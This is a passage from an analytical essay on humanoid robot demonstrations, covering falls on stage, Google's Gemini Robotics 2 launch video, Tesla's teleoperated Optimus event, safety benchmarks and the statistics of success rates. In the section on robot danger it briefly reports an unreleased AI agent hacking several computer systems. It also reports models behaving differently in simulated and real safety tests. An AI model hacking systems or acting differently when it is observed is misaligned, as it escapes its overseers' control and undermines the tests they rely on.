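Most of the guide's questions also apply to failures. A viewer can ask who was controlling the robot, whether the floor and lighting were new to it, and whether someone has slowed down or cut the clip. Levine's demand for large-scale tests applies too. A video of one fall or one success can't show how often the robot fails, because it leaves out the other attempts.

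A few extra attempts reveal little about how often a robot falls. If IRON's "several" successful walks at the mall meant four, it fell in one of five walks, or 20%, but with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. The Valkyrie tests are more informative, with ten falls in 33 runs, or 30%. Even so, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 15% to 50%, and the team changed the robot's hardware and software between runs.

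Social media also favours falls over uneventful shows. If humanoids made 1,000 public appearances in a year and fell in 1% of them, people could film about ten falls, and few would share the other 990 performances. In May 2026 a humanoid collapsed while dancing to "Billie Jean" at a robot store's event in Shenzhen. The Daily Mail covered it, as did the Armenian news site Panorama.am in *Robot collapses mid-performance while dancing to Billie Jean* (2026). The dance probably wouldn't have received such distant coverage if the robot had finished it.

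Spectacular successes are selected in a similar way. In April 2026 a humanoid won a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human world record. West Coast Stat Views' *We need to talk about this clip* (2026) complained that stories like this leave out key context and compared the practical value of such feats to that of a Rube Goldberg contest, in which students build needlessly complicated machines. The comparison is too dismissive of the engineering, since covering 21 km at about 7 metres per second is hard on motors, joints and batteries. But a winning time is only the best result in the field, so viewers can't judge from it how the other robots did or how the winner would cope in a kitchen.

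### Why live failures still matter

Public falls can reveal what companies leave out of their own videos. In October 2026 the Chinese manufacturer Unitree released a video of its new H2-X humanoid kicking in a car door and doing a flip off a platform about 4 metres high. Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) reports that a day later, at an event in Hangzhou, the robot failed a side flip and lost part of a leg. The video showed that the H2-X could do difficult stunts at least once, but only the live event showed that a failed stunt could break the robot.

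Developers see many more falls than the public does, so a robot's fall on stage is often the kind they have already seen in the laboratory. After the 2015 finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US military competition for disaster-response robots, a Robohub article urged readers not to be fooled by the popular videos of robots falling. It said that developers almost always test such heavy robots with a crane, hoist or tether to catch them during "the many falls that occur".

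How much a live fall reveals about a robot's reliability depends partly on why people were watching. Journalists had gone to see AIdol before anyone knew that it would fall. A robot that fell only once in a thousand appearances would have been very unlikely to fall at its debut, so AIdol was probably unreliable at the time, as Yuzhakov's warning had suggested. The "Billie Jean" robot's fall is weaker evidence of unreliability, since most people heard of that robot only because it fell.

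Even rare falls matter when people are close by. IRON weighs 70 kg, and Tangermann reports that someone broke its fall. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom Béchard quotes in Scientific American, advises people to stay at least 3 metres away from a full-size walking robot, but a humanoid handing out water bottles has to come closer than that.

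## TechRadar's comparison of the collapse with Google's video

Lance Ulanoff, TechRadar's editor at large, wrote an article contrasting the Computex clip with Google's launch video. Many outlets covered one event or the other, but this seems to be the only article that compares them. It appeared after Google's release on 30 July and before 5:20 p.m. New York time on 31 July, when Ulanoff added an update from Qualcomm.

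Ulanoff ranks humanoids on the Cantril ladder, a survey scale on which people rate their own lives from the worst possible to the best possible. He puts the fallen robot on the bottom step and Apollo 2, running Gemini Robotics 2, at the top. He argues that most humanoids belong nearer the bottom, and says he is tired of companies promising home robots this year or even within five years. He sees the main obstacle as the complexity of homes, offices and streets, which aren't laid out to help robots avoid mistakes. He thinks an AI system that controls the whole body and adapts to its surroundings might overcome that, and suspects the fallen robot "would have done better" with one.

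His doubts about home robots are reasonable, but the two videos do little to support them. The suggestion about the fallen robot is the weakest part of his argument.

### A live event against a recorded video

The videos differ in almost every respect that matters for a comparison.

| | Computex clip | Google's video |
|---|---|---|
| Occasion | One appearance in front of an audience | Recorded scenes |
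| Product being promoted | Qualcomm's robotics computer | Google's AI models |
| Robot | NEURA's 4NE1 | Apptronik's Apollo 2 |
| Who picked the footage | People sharing it online | Google |
| What viewers remember | A fall that Qualcomm blames on communications | Success at handling objects |

A company filming a demonstration can do another take when the robot fails. If a robot completes a chore in 30% of attempts, ten takes will include at least one success about 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). A robot that succeeds in 95% of its stage appearances will still fail in front of an audience once in twenty appearances, on average. The less reliable robot can therefore easily end up in the better video. Parada doesn't say how many takes Google needed. It may have needed only one, but nobody can tell from the finished scenes.

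Live shows are also harder for reasons unrelated to the robot's abilities. Engineers can't postpone the speech when a sensor gives odd readings. A trade-show hall is full of phones and other wireless equipment, which could have caused interference at Computex if the lost messages were sent by radio. The robot also has to stay upright until the speaker finishes, while a video can end as soon as the robot completes its chore.

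The 4NE1 had finished its main job, carrying the computer to the presenter, before anything went wrong. Someone scoring only that task might well have recorded a success and stopped watching. Ulanoff finds the robot's walk unimpressive and compares it to a 1960s vision of future robots, but Google's robots are slow too, as Parada acknowledges.

A fair comparison would give both robots the same task on the same floor and count every attempt. Google has since moved a little closer to that. On 10 November it released a successor model, and 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them, succeeding 96% of the time. A working factory is a tougher setting than a film set, but Google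 hasn't disclosed the number of attempts or how long each one took. The new model controlled the arms and hands, so the result is little evidence of how well Apollo 2 stays on its feet.

### Which robots belong near the bottom

Ulanoff sorts humanoids into two camps, with most in the "Qualcomm-chip-powered" one and few in the "Apollo and DeepMind" one. These labels don't work because a robot needs both a chip and an AI model. In a January announcement from Qualcomm (2026), Brett Adcock, who runs the humanoid maker Figure, called Qualcomm's platform "a valuable building block" for Figure's plans. Robots with Qualcomm chips don't all perform poorly.

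The fallen robot's nearest equivalent to Gemini Robotics 2 was probably NEURA's software. NEURA supplies the "embodied AI" in its partnership with Qualcomm, although the two companies also jointly develop what they call "Brain + Nervous System" designs. At Computex, the robot was mainly a prop for delivering Qualcomm's product. It did not have to recognise an unfamiliar object or plan a task, so its fall is poor evidence of how NEURA's AI compares with Google's.

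If Ulanoff means that most humanoids are disappointing, there is better evidence for that than the clip. *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can't multitask* describes the Robotics Summit in Boston in late May, where the people who build the robots contradicted the brochures. It concludes that humanoids are still far from doing many different jobs on command. That judgement is informed by people who would gain from a more optimistic one, but like Ulanoff's "majority", it isn't based on a count.

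Ulanoff's example of humanoid robotics at its best is also weaker than it looks. His main evidence of Google's progress is Apollo 2 tying up a rubbish bag, which he says it did without training on the task, although WIRED's account of the training casts doubt on that. The robot used five-fingered hands, and Google itself considers this kind of task its weak spot. In a chart caption quoted in a vendor's blog post, Google DeepMind says that manipulation with several fingers "remains challenging", while rating its results for whole-body tasks and two-fingered grippers as medium to high.

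### Would Google's software have kept the robot standing?

Ulanoff's guess that the battery might have run out undermines his suggestion. No AI model can hold up a robot whose motors have no power, so if he was right, Google's software would have made no difference.

His explanation of why Google's approach is better is also muddled. TechRadar contrasts "wholly centralized" control with robots in which separate sensors make choices about movement while a person teleoperates or preprograms the main actions. Sensors only take measurements, so he presumably means separate programs for separate parts of the body. The rest resembles Parada's complaint that most robots are "pre-programmed or teleoperated". But Google's system isn't wholly centralised, because it divides the work between a planner and a VLA, possibly with a separate controller for balance.

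Coordinated control of the whole body could prevent some falls. When Optimus threw up its arms in Miami, software commanding the arms and legs together might have shifted the hips to compensate, or raised the arms more slowly. The 4NE1, however, was standing still. If Qualcomm is right that messages went missing, one central program could even be a disadvantage, because every joint would depend on it for commands.

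If the 4NE1 lost contact with a computer offstage, software running on the robot itself, such as On-Device 2, could have avoided the problem. But Apollo 2 uses the larger model to walk across a room, and Parada doesn't say where that model runs. If it runs on a remote server, using it to control the 4NE1 would have added another connection that could fail.

Google doesn't claim that its models handle this kind of fault. In the card for On-Device 2, Google DeepMind advises robot makers to add "hardware-specific functional safety mechanisms", meaning protections designed for a particular machine. Qualcomm's safe-collapse sounds like one of these. A 4NE1 running Google's software would still have needed something similar, and might have collapsed in much the same way. ER 2 can safely stop a robot when a person comes too close, but that is a response to people, not to faults, and a two-legged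 robot still has to balance after it stops.

To support Ulanoff's suspicion, someone would first need the robot's logs to establish where the messages were lost. Engineers could then install each company's software on the same 4NE1, hang the robot from a safety tether, interrupt its messages for a fixed time and count the falls. Researchers have run a similar test by cutting a humanoid's motor torque for half a second. If the robot fell in half of the interruptions with one system and a quarter with the other, the engineers would need about 60 trials of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

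Google's model would also have to work on the 4NE1, but the July launch showed whole-body control only on Apollo 2.

### The update of 31 July

The original article said it wasn't clear why the robot had collapsed. Ulanoff suggested the battery or an onboard error as possible causes, and noted that an onboard error would be a poor advertisement for Qualcomm's chip. In the update, he reported that Qualcomm had written to say the robot was not a Qualcomm humanoid, although it ran on the company's chip. He also quoted Qualcomm's statement, which blamed a communication glitch.

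Qualcomm's explanation was public three days before TechRadar added it in an update. A Life.ru report timestamped 11:17 p.m. Moscow time on 28 July carries most of the same statement in Russian, attributed to a company spokeswoman. That was more than a day before Google released the video Ulanoff compared with the fall. Tom's Hardware added the English statement at 11:30 a.m. New York time on 31 July, almost six hours before TechRadar.

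The Russian timestamp isn't conclusive, since an outlet can add a quotation later without marking the change, and Life.ru doesn't explain how it obtained the statement. Deccan Chronicle credits the same explanation to an unnamed news report, so the statement was also circulating among outlets. An American journalist could easily have missed a Russian article, but Qualcomm was answering questions about the fall, so asking the company before publication would probably have produced the explanation. That would still have been only Qualcomm's version, so TechRadar could reasonably call the cause "not clear", but it had less reason to suggest a flat battery as the cause without including the company's account.

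Ulanoff left the battery theory in the body of the article and put the update at the end, where readers who stop early won't see it. Even the updated version doesn't name NEURA, but it is clearer than Creative Bloq's, which still calls the machine "the company's robot" even though John added Qualcomm's statement there too.

### Research, sales promises and the change since 2025

The article is much better on the difference between research and sales promises than on the fall. Ulanoff writes that Gemini Robotics 2 is "still in the research phase", which was accurate because only selected partners could use the model that moves the robot. He contrasts this with the promises made by Tesla and Figure, and with those made about Neo. He warns readers not to conclude that such a robot will soon be on sale, as they easily could after watching Apollo 2 tidy a shelf.

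Ulanoff has covered robotics for 25 years. A reporter who has watched many launch dates slip has good reason to doubt new promises, but that experience is less useful for working out why one robot fell.

Ulanoff is more trusting of Google, suggesting that Gemini Robotics 2 points towards "potentially safer" robots that could live among people without constant training and oversight. Google's later tests give some reason for caution about relaxing that oversight. In November, Google published a set of several hundred dangerous requests disguised as ordinary ones, and ER 2, the planner from the July release Ulanoff praised, resisted 82% of them, according to 凤凰网. A newer general-purpose model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 99.5%.

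Ulanoff's March 2025 TechRadar article on the first Gemini Robotics models, *Gemini just got physical and you should prepare for a robot revolution*, had a very different tone. It described a pair of robot arms dunking a tiny basketball and following a bowl that someone kept moving. Ulanoff found them "impressive to watch". He also praised an earlier video in which Figure's humanoid handed a person an apple. By July 2026, he listed Figure among the companies promising too much.

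The two articles are closer in substance than their headlines suggest. In 2025 Ulanoff noticed that Google had mostly shown arms and hands without a body, and he ended by warning that a home robot running Gemini might be some time away. In 2026 he put that warning first and the hopeful part about Google later. In both articles he thought Google's models could speed up other companies' work, and he largely accepted Google's claim that the models could do tasks they hadn't been trained on.

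Google's robots had improved a great deal between the two articles, so worse results from Google can't explain the gloomier tone. Ulanoff attributes it to the many humanoids that still disappoint him and to the companies promising robots for the home. His impatience with promises for 2026 is easy to share, but his doubt about the next five years is riskier. Google went from arms at a table to a walking humanoid in about sixteen months, and had Apollo 2 sorting parts on car production lines just over three months after that. Homes are much less predictable than production lines, but at that pace robots could improve a lot in five years.

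## Engadget's questions about autonomy, training and safety

Ulanoff ranked Google's video highest without asking how Google had made it. Lawrence Bonk raised that question in Engadget's report on the launch. He says he is "fairly skeptical of this stuff" but relies on Google's assurance that the video shows "real-time footage" of "fully autonomous" robots. A reporter without access to the model could hardly have done more on launch day, and Bonk makes clear that the claims are Google's by writing that the company "promises" them.

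### What Google's two assurances rule out

"Real-time" means that nobody sped up the footage. Viewers can sometimes check this claim by timing a falling object in the shot. Something that drops 75 cm from a table lands in about 0.4 seconds, or 12 frames of ordinary video. At double speed, the drop would last only six frames.

"Fully autonomous" rules out remote control, which viewers can't detect on film, and should also rule out a fixed routine. *Tesla Demonstrated its Optimus Robot* (2024), a blog post based partly on an interview with the roboticist Christian Hubicki, distinguishes between pre-programmed, autonomous and teleoperated robots. A company could loosely call a pre-programmed robot autonomous because nobody steers it while it moves. But if someone moved the watering can, the robot would keep reaching for the same spot. A robot controlled by a VLA works from fresh camera images,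 so it should adjust its reach. Google could have shown this by moving the can halfway through the task.

Both assurances could be true of a heavily prepared demonstration. Google could have filmed many attempts and kept the best. Engineers could have cleared the floor, turned the can's handle towards the robot, and had the robot practise with that can for weeks. A cut between two real-time shots can also hide a failed grasp or a long pause. For this reason, a Reddit user quoted in Utomo's blog post asked for long continuous shots instead of reels of five-second clips.

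People can also help without touching the controls, by resetting the scene, repeating an instruction or standing by with an emergency stop. A Google DeepMind picture that Utomo reproduces shows three researchers watching from behind laptops as Apollo 2 reaches into a bin. They may only have been recording data, but a robot working alone in someone's kitchen wouldn't have researchers watching it.

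### What happened at Tesla's event in 2024

Bonk contrasts Google's robots with Tesla's Optimus, whose "high-profile demo was proven to have used teleoperators". The article doesn't name the demo, but the description fits Tesla's "We, Robot" event, held on 10 October 2024 at the Warner Bros. studio lot in Burbank, California. Optimus robots there poured drinks, gave high fives and played rock, paper, scissors with guests. According to PC Gamer, Elon Musk told the audience that Optimus was "not a canned video" and that people could walk right up to the robots.

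Some guests soon said on social media that the robots had help. In one video, an Optimus robot told a guest, "Today, I'm assisted by a human; I'm not yet fully autonomous", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in Fortune (2025). PC Gamer also repeated a report by the car site Jalopnik that Tesla employees had controlled the robots the entire time, but noted that this was unconfirmed.

Five days after the event, two Bloomberg reporters confirmed part of the story in the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla Optimus bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024). Their anonymous sources said that employees elsewhere had overseen many of the robots' interactions with guests, but that the robots had walked without outside control. One source said Musk had asked for the robots only about three weeks beforehand, which left too little time to prepare the software. Tesla didn't immediately respond to the reporters.

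"Proven" is a strong word for a claim based on anonymous sources and a robot's remark, presumably spoken by its operator. Still, the accounts agree that the robots were remotely controlled, and people standing a few metres away had not realised it. Gene Munster, who manages an investment firm, said he had been "fooled" at the event.

The Burbank robots also show that a robot can be partly autonomous and partly teleoperated. Software moved their legs, while people controlled at least some of their hand movements and what they said to guests. If Google means "fully" literally, its claim excludes that kind of mixture. Optimus could already walk by itself in 2024, so walking alone wasn't new in July 2026. The harder part was combining walking with useful work by the hands.

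The contrast is a little unfair to Tesla, because it compares Google's chosen footage with an event 21 months earlier and doesn't show how Optimus worked in 2026. Bonk's point about Musk's forecasts is stronger. Musk had predicted that Tesla would have 1,000 Optimus robots in its factories by the end of 2025, which Bonk says didn't happen. He had also predicted that sales would eventually reach $10 trillion. Bonk notes that Google had no plans to sell robots to consumers soon.

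### Had Google trained the robot to tie the bag?

The coverage contains four statements about training that are hard to reconcile.

| Source | Statement |
|---|---|
| Google's product page | The model can complete a variety of tasks even without training on them |
| TechRadar | The robots had no training on tying up a rubbish bag |
| WIRED | Google trained the model for the demonstrated tasks with teleoperation, video examples and simulations |
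| Engadget | Google specifically trained the model for every task in the video |

Engadget probably isn't an independent source on the training. Bonk credits WIRED for a quotation from Parada and lists the same three kinds of training in the same order. But WIRED mentioned a few examples and wrote only that Google had trained the model "to perform these tasks", which Bonk changed to "every task in the video". Slashdot's *Google's Gemini Can Now Stomp Around as a Humanoid Robot* (2026) quotes WIRED's passage at length, so someone who read all three sites would have seen the same account of the training three times.

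The disagreement is therefore between WIRED and TechRadar, and WIRED is more believable about the bag. Its reporter, Will Knight, interviewed Parada, and tying rubbish bags is one of the tasks his article names at the start. Knight adds that AI models can't yet perform a wide range of complex tasks without specific training. TechRadar gives no source for its claim. Ulanoff quotes Google's website elsewhere in the article, and may have taken the site's general statement about untrained tasks to cover the bag.

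Google's developer post also suggests that bag-tying was a routine laboratory exercise. Hansen and Xu cite it, along with tightening a light bulb, as a task that ER 2 can check for completion. That doesn't prove that the VLA had practised it, but it makes it unlikely that the robot was improvising.

The product page can still be right, because the model might manage other tasks without training. How impressive that would be depends on what was new. If a robot had learned to tie one kind of bag on one laboratory bench, a thinner bag would be a new object, and a dim kitchen with a lower worktop would be a new room. Tying shoelaces would be a new task, because the robot would need a sequence of movements it had never learned.

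A model can also perform a task on a robot that was not used to teach it that task. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the Apollo humanoid could perform tasks shown only to the two-armed ALOHA 2 during training. Apollo 2 could similarly tie a bag that it had never practised with, as long as another robot had. TechRadar's sentence would then be literally true of the robot but misleading about the model, which would have learned from the other robot's practice. Nothing in the launch material indicates that this happened with the bag.

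Google's best-known example of an untrained task comes from its work on the 2025 models. In *How we built the new family of Gemini Robotics models*, Parada recalls asking a robot for a "slam dunk" with a toy basketball hoop. The robot had never seen anything related to basketball, but it succeeded on its first try. Although the objects and words were new, the movement was probably more familiar, since dunking a toy ball means picking up a small object and releasing it over an opening. The underlying Gemini model could supply the meaning of "slam dunk" from its general training, but it couldn't so easily supply the finger movements for tying a knot in a slippery bag, which have to adjust as the bag changes shape with every pull.

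Google is more cautious in its technical documents. In the model card for On-Device 2, the smaller VLA, Google DeepMind says the model has a limited ability to generalise to "out of distribution" tasks, meaning tasks unlike those it was trained on. The company says the model is competitive with larger VLAs on familiar tasks, which leaves open how much better the larger VLA is on unfamiliar ones. Google could settle this by naming the tasks it kept out of training and publishing a separate success rate for them.

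### The danger of a mistaken robot

Bonk's last caveat is that AI "gets stuff wrong", which is frustrating in a search result but "potentially deadly" in a heavy robot the size of a person. Knight writes in WIRED that earlier research had found unexpected and sometimes dangerous behaviour when advanced AI models controlled robots, and mentions an unreleased OpenAI agent that had recently hacked several computer systems. Parada told WIRED that the safety question is "even more pressing" for robots because people will put them in so many different situations.

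Slashdot's excerpt leaves out Knight's warning but includes Google's reassurance that every layer of the system has guardrails. The first comment below the excerpt is titled "Scary".

A robot can hurt someone by making a bad decision, such as carrying boiling water past a toddler, or by falling over while carrying out a good one. Bonk's comparison with a wrong search result fits bad decisions better. Google's new safety work also deals mostly with decisions, while the collapse at Computex was a physical failure.

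### Google's layers of protection

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, a web page written for the previous generation of models, compares the company's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but a hazard has to get through every slice to cause an accident. The slices are semantic, physical and operational safety. Semantic safety means recognizing that a situation is dangerous. In Google's example, a model watches a video of a child near an electrical outlet and works out the last moment someone could step in.

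Google DeepMind's 2025 *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* recommends separate low-level controllers that prevent collisions and limit force. These controllers can protect people even if the planner misunderstands a scene.

The layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If three layers each independently missed one hazard in ten, only one hazard in a thousand would get through all three. But a planner and a VLA that rely on the same cameras could both miss a person behind a shelf, so the second layer would add no protection in that case.

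The most concrete new protection is that the robot stops for people. Hansen and Xu write that ER 2 halted a humanoid when someone was nearby and resumed only once the area was clear. The Gadgeteer points out that Google hasn't published a success rate for this behaviour. Google warned that the previous generation's equivalent feature was "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", so a factory couldn't replace certified sensors and barriers with it.

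Google did publish scores on two related benchmarks. ER 2 scored far higher than its predecessor, ER 1.6, in the chart figures Utomo copied from the launch post.

| Model | Following safety instructions | Human proximity, 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |

Much of ER 2's improvement in following instructions was catching up with general-purpose models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which already scored above 90%. ER 2 beat the better of them by only two points. Its lead in detecting people is larger and more useful for a robot.

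Even so, 93% is low for a safety device. If every error were a missed person and each encounter were independent, a robot that encountered ten people would have about a 52% chance of missing at least one (1 − 0.93¹⁰). The real risk could be lower, because some errors may be false alarms and a robot usually has several chances to detect the same person.

The results also depend heavily on the test. In November, Google DeepMind advertised better safety in the successor model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, and InfoQ repeated that aim in its headline, *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More Dexterous* (2026). Yet ER 2 did worse on the disguised dangerous requests that Google published that month. A planner can follow nearly every explicit safety rule and still miss a danger that nobody mentions.

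### What ASIMOV-Agentic tests

Google released ASIMOV-Agentic, a new safety benchmark, alongside the July models. An earlier version, ASIMOV-2.0, mainly tested whether AI models understood physical danger. *ARC* (2026), a paper proposing rules for deployed robots, reports that the main result of ASIMOV-2.0 was that every leading model tested broke at least 30% of the constraints when it had to consider a robot's physical limits, the laws of physics and images together. The models tested were from 2025 and included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

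ASIMOV-Agentic evaluates how a planner behaves while directing a robot. Google DeepMind's *Evals* page describes four abilities. The planner should refuse tasks that break operating limits, such as lifting more than the arm can hold. It should order a protective stop if the hardware develops a fault or a person comes too close. It should keep the VLA from attempting impossible or unfamiliar tasks when confidence is low, and it should ask a person for help when an instruction is ambiguous. For instance, if there are two cups on a table and someone says "bring me the cup", the planner should ask which one.

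The rule about unfamiliar tasks seems to conflict with Google's product page, which advertises the ability to do things without training. The two are compatible if the planner can identify which new tasks the VLA can handle. But Google evidently considers untrained tasks a possible hazard as well as a selling point.

News reports described the benchmark loosely. SiliconANGLE presented it as a test of whether robots can avoid collisions and other risks, which covers only part of Google's list. Engadget called it a benchmark "for detecting whether a command will lead to a harmful outcome", which readers could easily mistake for a filter running inside the robot. A benchmark is used to evaluate a system beforehand and can't intervene while the robot is operating.

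The launch announcements by Parada and by Hansen and Xu also give no ASIMOV-Agentic score. In the model card for ER 2, Google DeepMind refers readers to a separate safety report for the new evaluations. The benchmark shows that Google had worked out what a safe planner should do, but without a score it isn't evidence that ER 2 does it.

*ARC* calls the benchmark "necessary but insufficient" because it tests only the model. A good score wouldn't certify a complete robot or establish what that robot may do at a particular site. This criticism supports the paper's own proposal for additional layers, but it is sound, since the same planner could direct a small arm behind a fence or a 70 kg humanoid in a nursery.

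*LEASH* (2026) reports further problems in tests on physical robots. Four leading models, including Gemini 4 Argon, had to move a cleaver around a person's hand and pass someone a small knife. None completed either task safely on the physical robot. Two of the models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, had rarely declined such tasks in simulation but were more cautious around real people. Refusing to pass a knife is safer than passing it badly, but it makes a robot less useful in a kitchen. The change in behaviour also means that a simulated safety score may not predict what a model does near a person.

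### Why a safe planner can still end up on the floor

The part of ASIMOV-Agentic about hardware faults comes closest to what happened at Computex. If ER 2 had been directing the 4NE1 and noticed the communication fault, the benchmark's correct response would have been a protective stop. ER 2 could have received full credit for that decision even if the robot had still crashed to the stage in its safe-collapse.

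A planner is also too slow to catch a robot that has begun to fall, since a small lean can roughly quadruple in half a second. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a benchmark for language models that direct humanoids, allows a robot half a second to stop after its camera disconnects, because a model in the cloud needs time to receive the alert and reply. A simple fixed program on the robot could react almost at once.

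Utomo notes that Google's streaming service for ER 2 accepts only one image per second. At that rate, the planner would receive only one or two images of a robot like the 4NE1 toppling over. Balance therefore has to depend on faster controllers, which a test of the planner doesn't measure. *LEASH* identifies a related problem, which is that handing a long movement to a VLA makes the robot faster but harder to supervise.

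A planner is more useful before a fall begins. One rule in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* requires the robot to start sitting down within ten seconds of its battery dropping below 15%. If a flat battery had caused the collapse, as Ulanoff guessed, following that rule could have prevented it.

The planner can also keep the robot away from people, but the safe distance depends on the robot's size. Google's human-proximity score is for a distance of one metre. A robot 1.75 metres tall that falls without bending can hit someone standing 1.75 metres from its feet.

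## The reports that gave success rates

Along with its July videos, Google published Gemini Robotics 2's success rates on individual tasks. The Next Web based much of its verdict on three of those rates. It cites Bloomberg for the 92% rate at unscrewing a light bulb, and the Chosun Daily, a South Korean newspaper, for the rates at tying a rubbish bag (44%) and sealing a ziplock bag (40%).

All three figures match charts that Google published on 30 July, though readers could take them for the findings of two separate news organisations. Humanoid Guide, which worked directly from Google's post, lists the same three rates and eight more. The Next Web introduces the three as DeepMind's "own numbers", so it doesn't suggest that Bloomberg or the Chosun Daily tested a robot.

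### Eleven rates from Google's charts

Humanoid Guide and Utomo both copied out the full set.

| Robot and hand | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from a table | 68.4% |
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo 2, Sharpa hands | Unscrew a bulb | 92% |
| Apollo 2, Sharpa hands | Tie a rubbish bag | 44% |
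| Apollo 2, Sharpa hands | Seal a ziplock bag | 40% |
| Apollo 2, Sharpa hands | Screw in a bulb | 36% |
| Apollo 2, Sharpa hands | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Franka Duo, two-fingered gripper | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| Franka Duo, two-fingered gripper | Put varied tools into kits | 78.9% |
| Franka Duo, two-fingered gripper | General pick and place | 74.2% |

The gap between the two bulb tasks is striking because the robot and hands were the same. Utomo says this is because unscrewing tolerates more error, while screwing in requires the hand to keep the bulb aligned as it turns. The thread holds a bulb straight until it comes free, but to fit one, the robot has to find the socket and start the thread without tilting the bulb. Engadget reports that the robot in Google's video screws a bulb in, which would make that clip an example of the task with the 36% success rate.

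The two-fingered gripper had higher success rates on all three of its tasks than the five-fingered Sharpa hands had on theirs, except for unscrewing a bulb. Utomo concludes that the extra joints made fine work worse, and Humanoid Guide describes a "widening gap" between the two. The charts don't establish either conclusion, because the gripper and the hands did different tasks, and results from a single date can't show that a gap is widening. A fairer comparison would have the Duo seal the same ziplock bag as the hands did.

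Apollo 2 was much worse at picking things up from the floor than from a shelf, as one would expect if bending makes balance harder. But the rates don't distinguish between kinds of failure, such as dropping the object and falling over, so nobody can use them to judge whether Apollo 2 is steadier on its feet than the humanoid that collapsed at Computex.

Two outlets presented the same charts very differently. The headline of 观点新媒体's *谷歌DeepMind推出Gemini Robotics 2 实现全身控制拆灯泡成功率92%* (2026) puts the 92% success rate for unscrewing a bulb directly after the words "whole-body control", although that task mainly tests the hand and all three whole-body rates were lower. The article itself does give the poor results. The French site Numerama promoted Lellouche's *Google dévoile Gemini Robotics 2, une IA pour robot humanoïde* (2026) with the 44% success rate for tying bags and the claim that robots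 without a human operator still can't do many things. However, a 44% success rate means the robot can tie a bag, though unreliably.

In figures that Utomo copied from Google's launch material, the planning model, ER 2, scored 74.0% when it directed a person teleoperating a robot, 60.0% when it directed a real VLA and 42.9% with a simulated one. Utomo suggests that the person makes up for vague instructions and recovers from bad grasps. Even with a human operator, ER 2 scored well below 100%, so better control of the hands probably wouldn't remove all the failures.

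### What the rates leave out

Parada's text doesn't give the number of attempts behind each rate, the time limit or the definition of success. Humanoid Guide and Utomo don't give them either, though they do identify the robot and hands used for each task.

The definition of success matters because a small change in it can turn a failure into a success. A bulb could count as screwed in when it stays put after the hand lets go, or only when it lights up. A ziplock bag could count as sealed with a centimetre still open. Academic papers often state their definitions. In *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026), for instance, a gear counts as assembled only if it sits stably after the robot releases it, and a lid counts as removed only if it is clear of the dish's rim. The paper reports how many of 30 attempts at each task succeeded.

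A time limit can change the result just as much. Suppose a robot ties 10 of 25 bags within one minute and another five within three minutes. The same performance gives a success rate of 40% with a one-minute limit and 60% with a three-minute limit.

All five success rates for the Sharpa hands are multiples of 4%, which suggests that Google made 25 attempts per task. The 92% would then be 23 successes and the 40% would be 10, though 50 or 100 attempts would also fit. The three whole-body rates aren't multiples of 4%, so Google must have used a different number of attempts for those or averaged several results.

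Google gave a few more success rates for On-Device 2, the smaller VLA, after adapting it to unfamiliar robots. According to the model card, more training data raised the rate from 6.7% to 53.3% on the SO101 and from 24.4% to 75.6% on the Dexmate. The previous version reached only 6.7% and 33.3%. The improvement is large, but the adapted model still failed nearly half the time on the SO101 and about a quarter of the time on the Dexmate. The card doesn't state the number of attempts either.

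### Why a robot that usually fails can look good on film

A video can be made from a single successful attempt. If a robot seals a ziplock bag in 40% of attempts, a film crew that allows five takes has about a 92% chance of recording at least one success (1 − 0.6⁵). The robot has the same chance of unscrewing a bulb in a single take. A viewer who saw both clips could not tell that the robot is much worse at sealing bags.

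This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, so that one failure doesn't make the next more likely, but they may not be. If the robot could seal 80% of thick plastic bags but no thin ones, and Google had tested equal numbers of each, the overall rate would still be 40%. A crew that picked a bag at random and used it for all five takes would get a good take only about half of the time, while a crew that knew to choose thick plastic would almost certainly get one. A company that has practised a task for weeks is likely to know which bag to use.

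A home robot usually has to complete several steps in a row. If each step works 92% of the time, three in a row all work only about 78% of the time (0.92³), and ten in a row 43% of the time. A robot with a 45.7% chance of picking a piece of rubbish off the floor and a 44% chance of tying the bag would manage both on the first try about one time in five. That figure is hypothetical, because Google measured the two tasks with different hands.

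Retries can make up for much of this. If the robot can try each of the three steps a second time and always notices when it has failed, its chance of finishing rises from 78% to 98%. But according to Utomo's table, ER 2 was 82.4% accurate at judging from video whether a task had succeeded. If the robot noticed 82.4% of its failures, its chance of finishing would be about 94%. Some failures, such as dropping the bulb on a hard floor, rule out a second attempt.

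### How much 25 attempts can show

Even an honest success rate is only an estimate. A robot whose true rate is 40% could easily succeed 8 times in 25 attempts one day and 12 times the next. The Wilson 95% interval is a standard way of expressing that uncertainty. It gives a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result, and a range calculated this way contains the true rate in about 95% of tests. *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* uses it for its 30-attempt tests. For a success rate p in n attempts, with z = 1.96, the two ends of the interval are:

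(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

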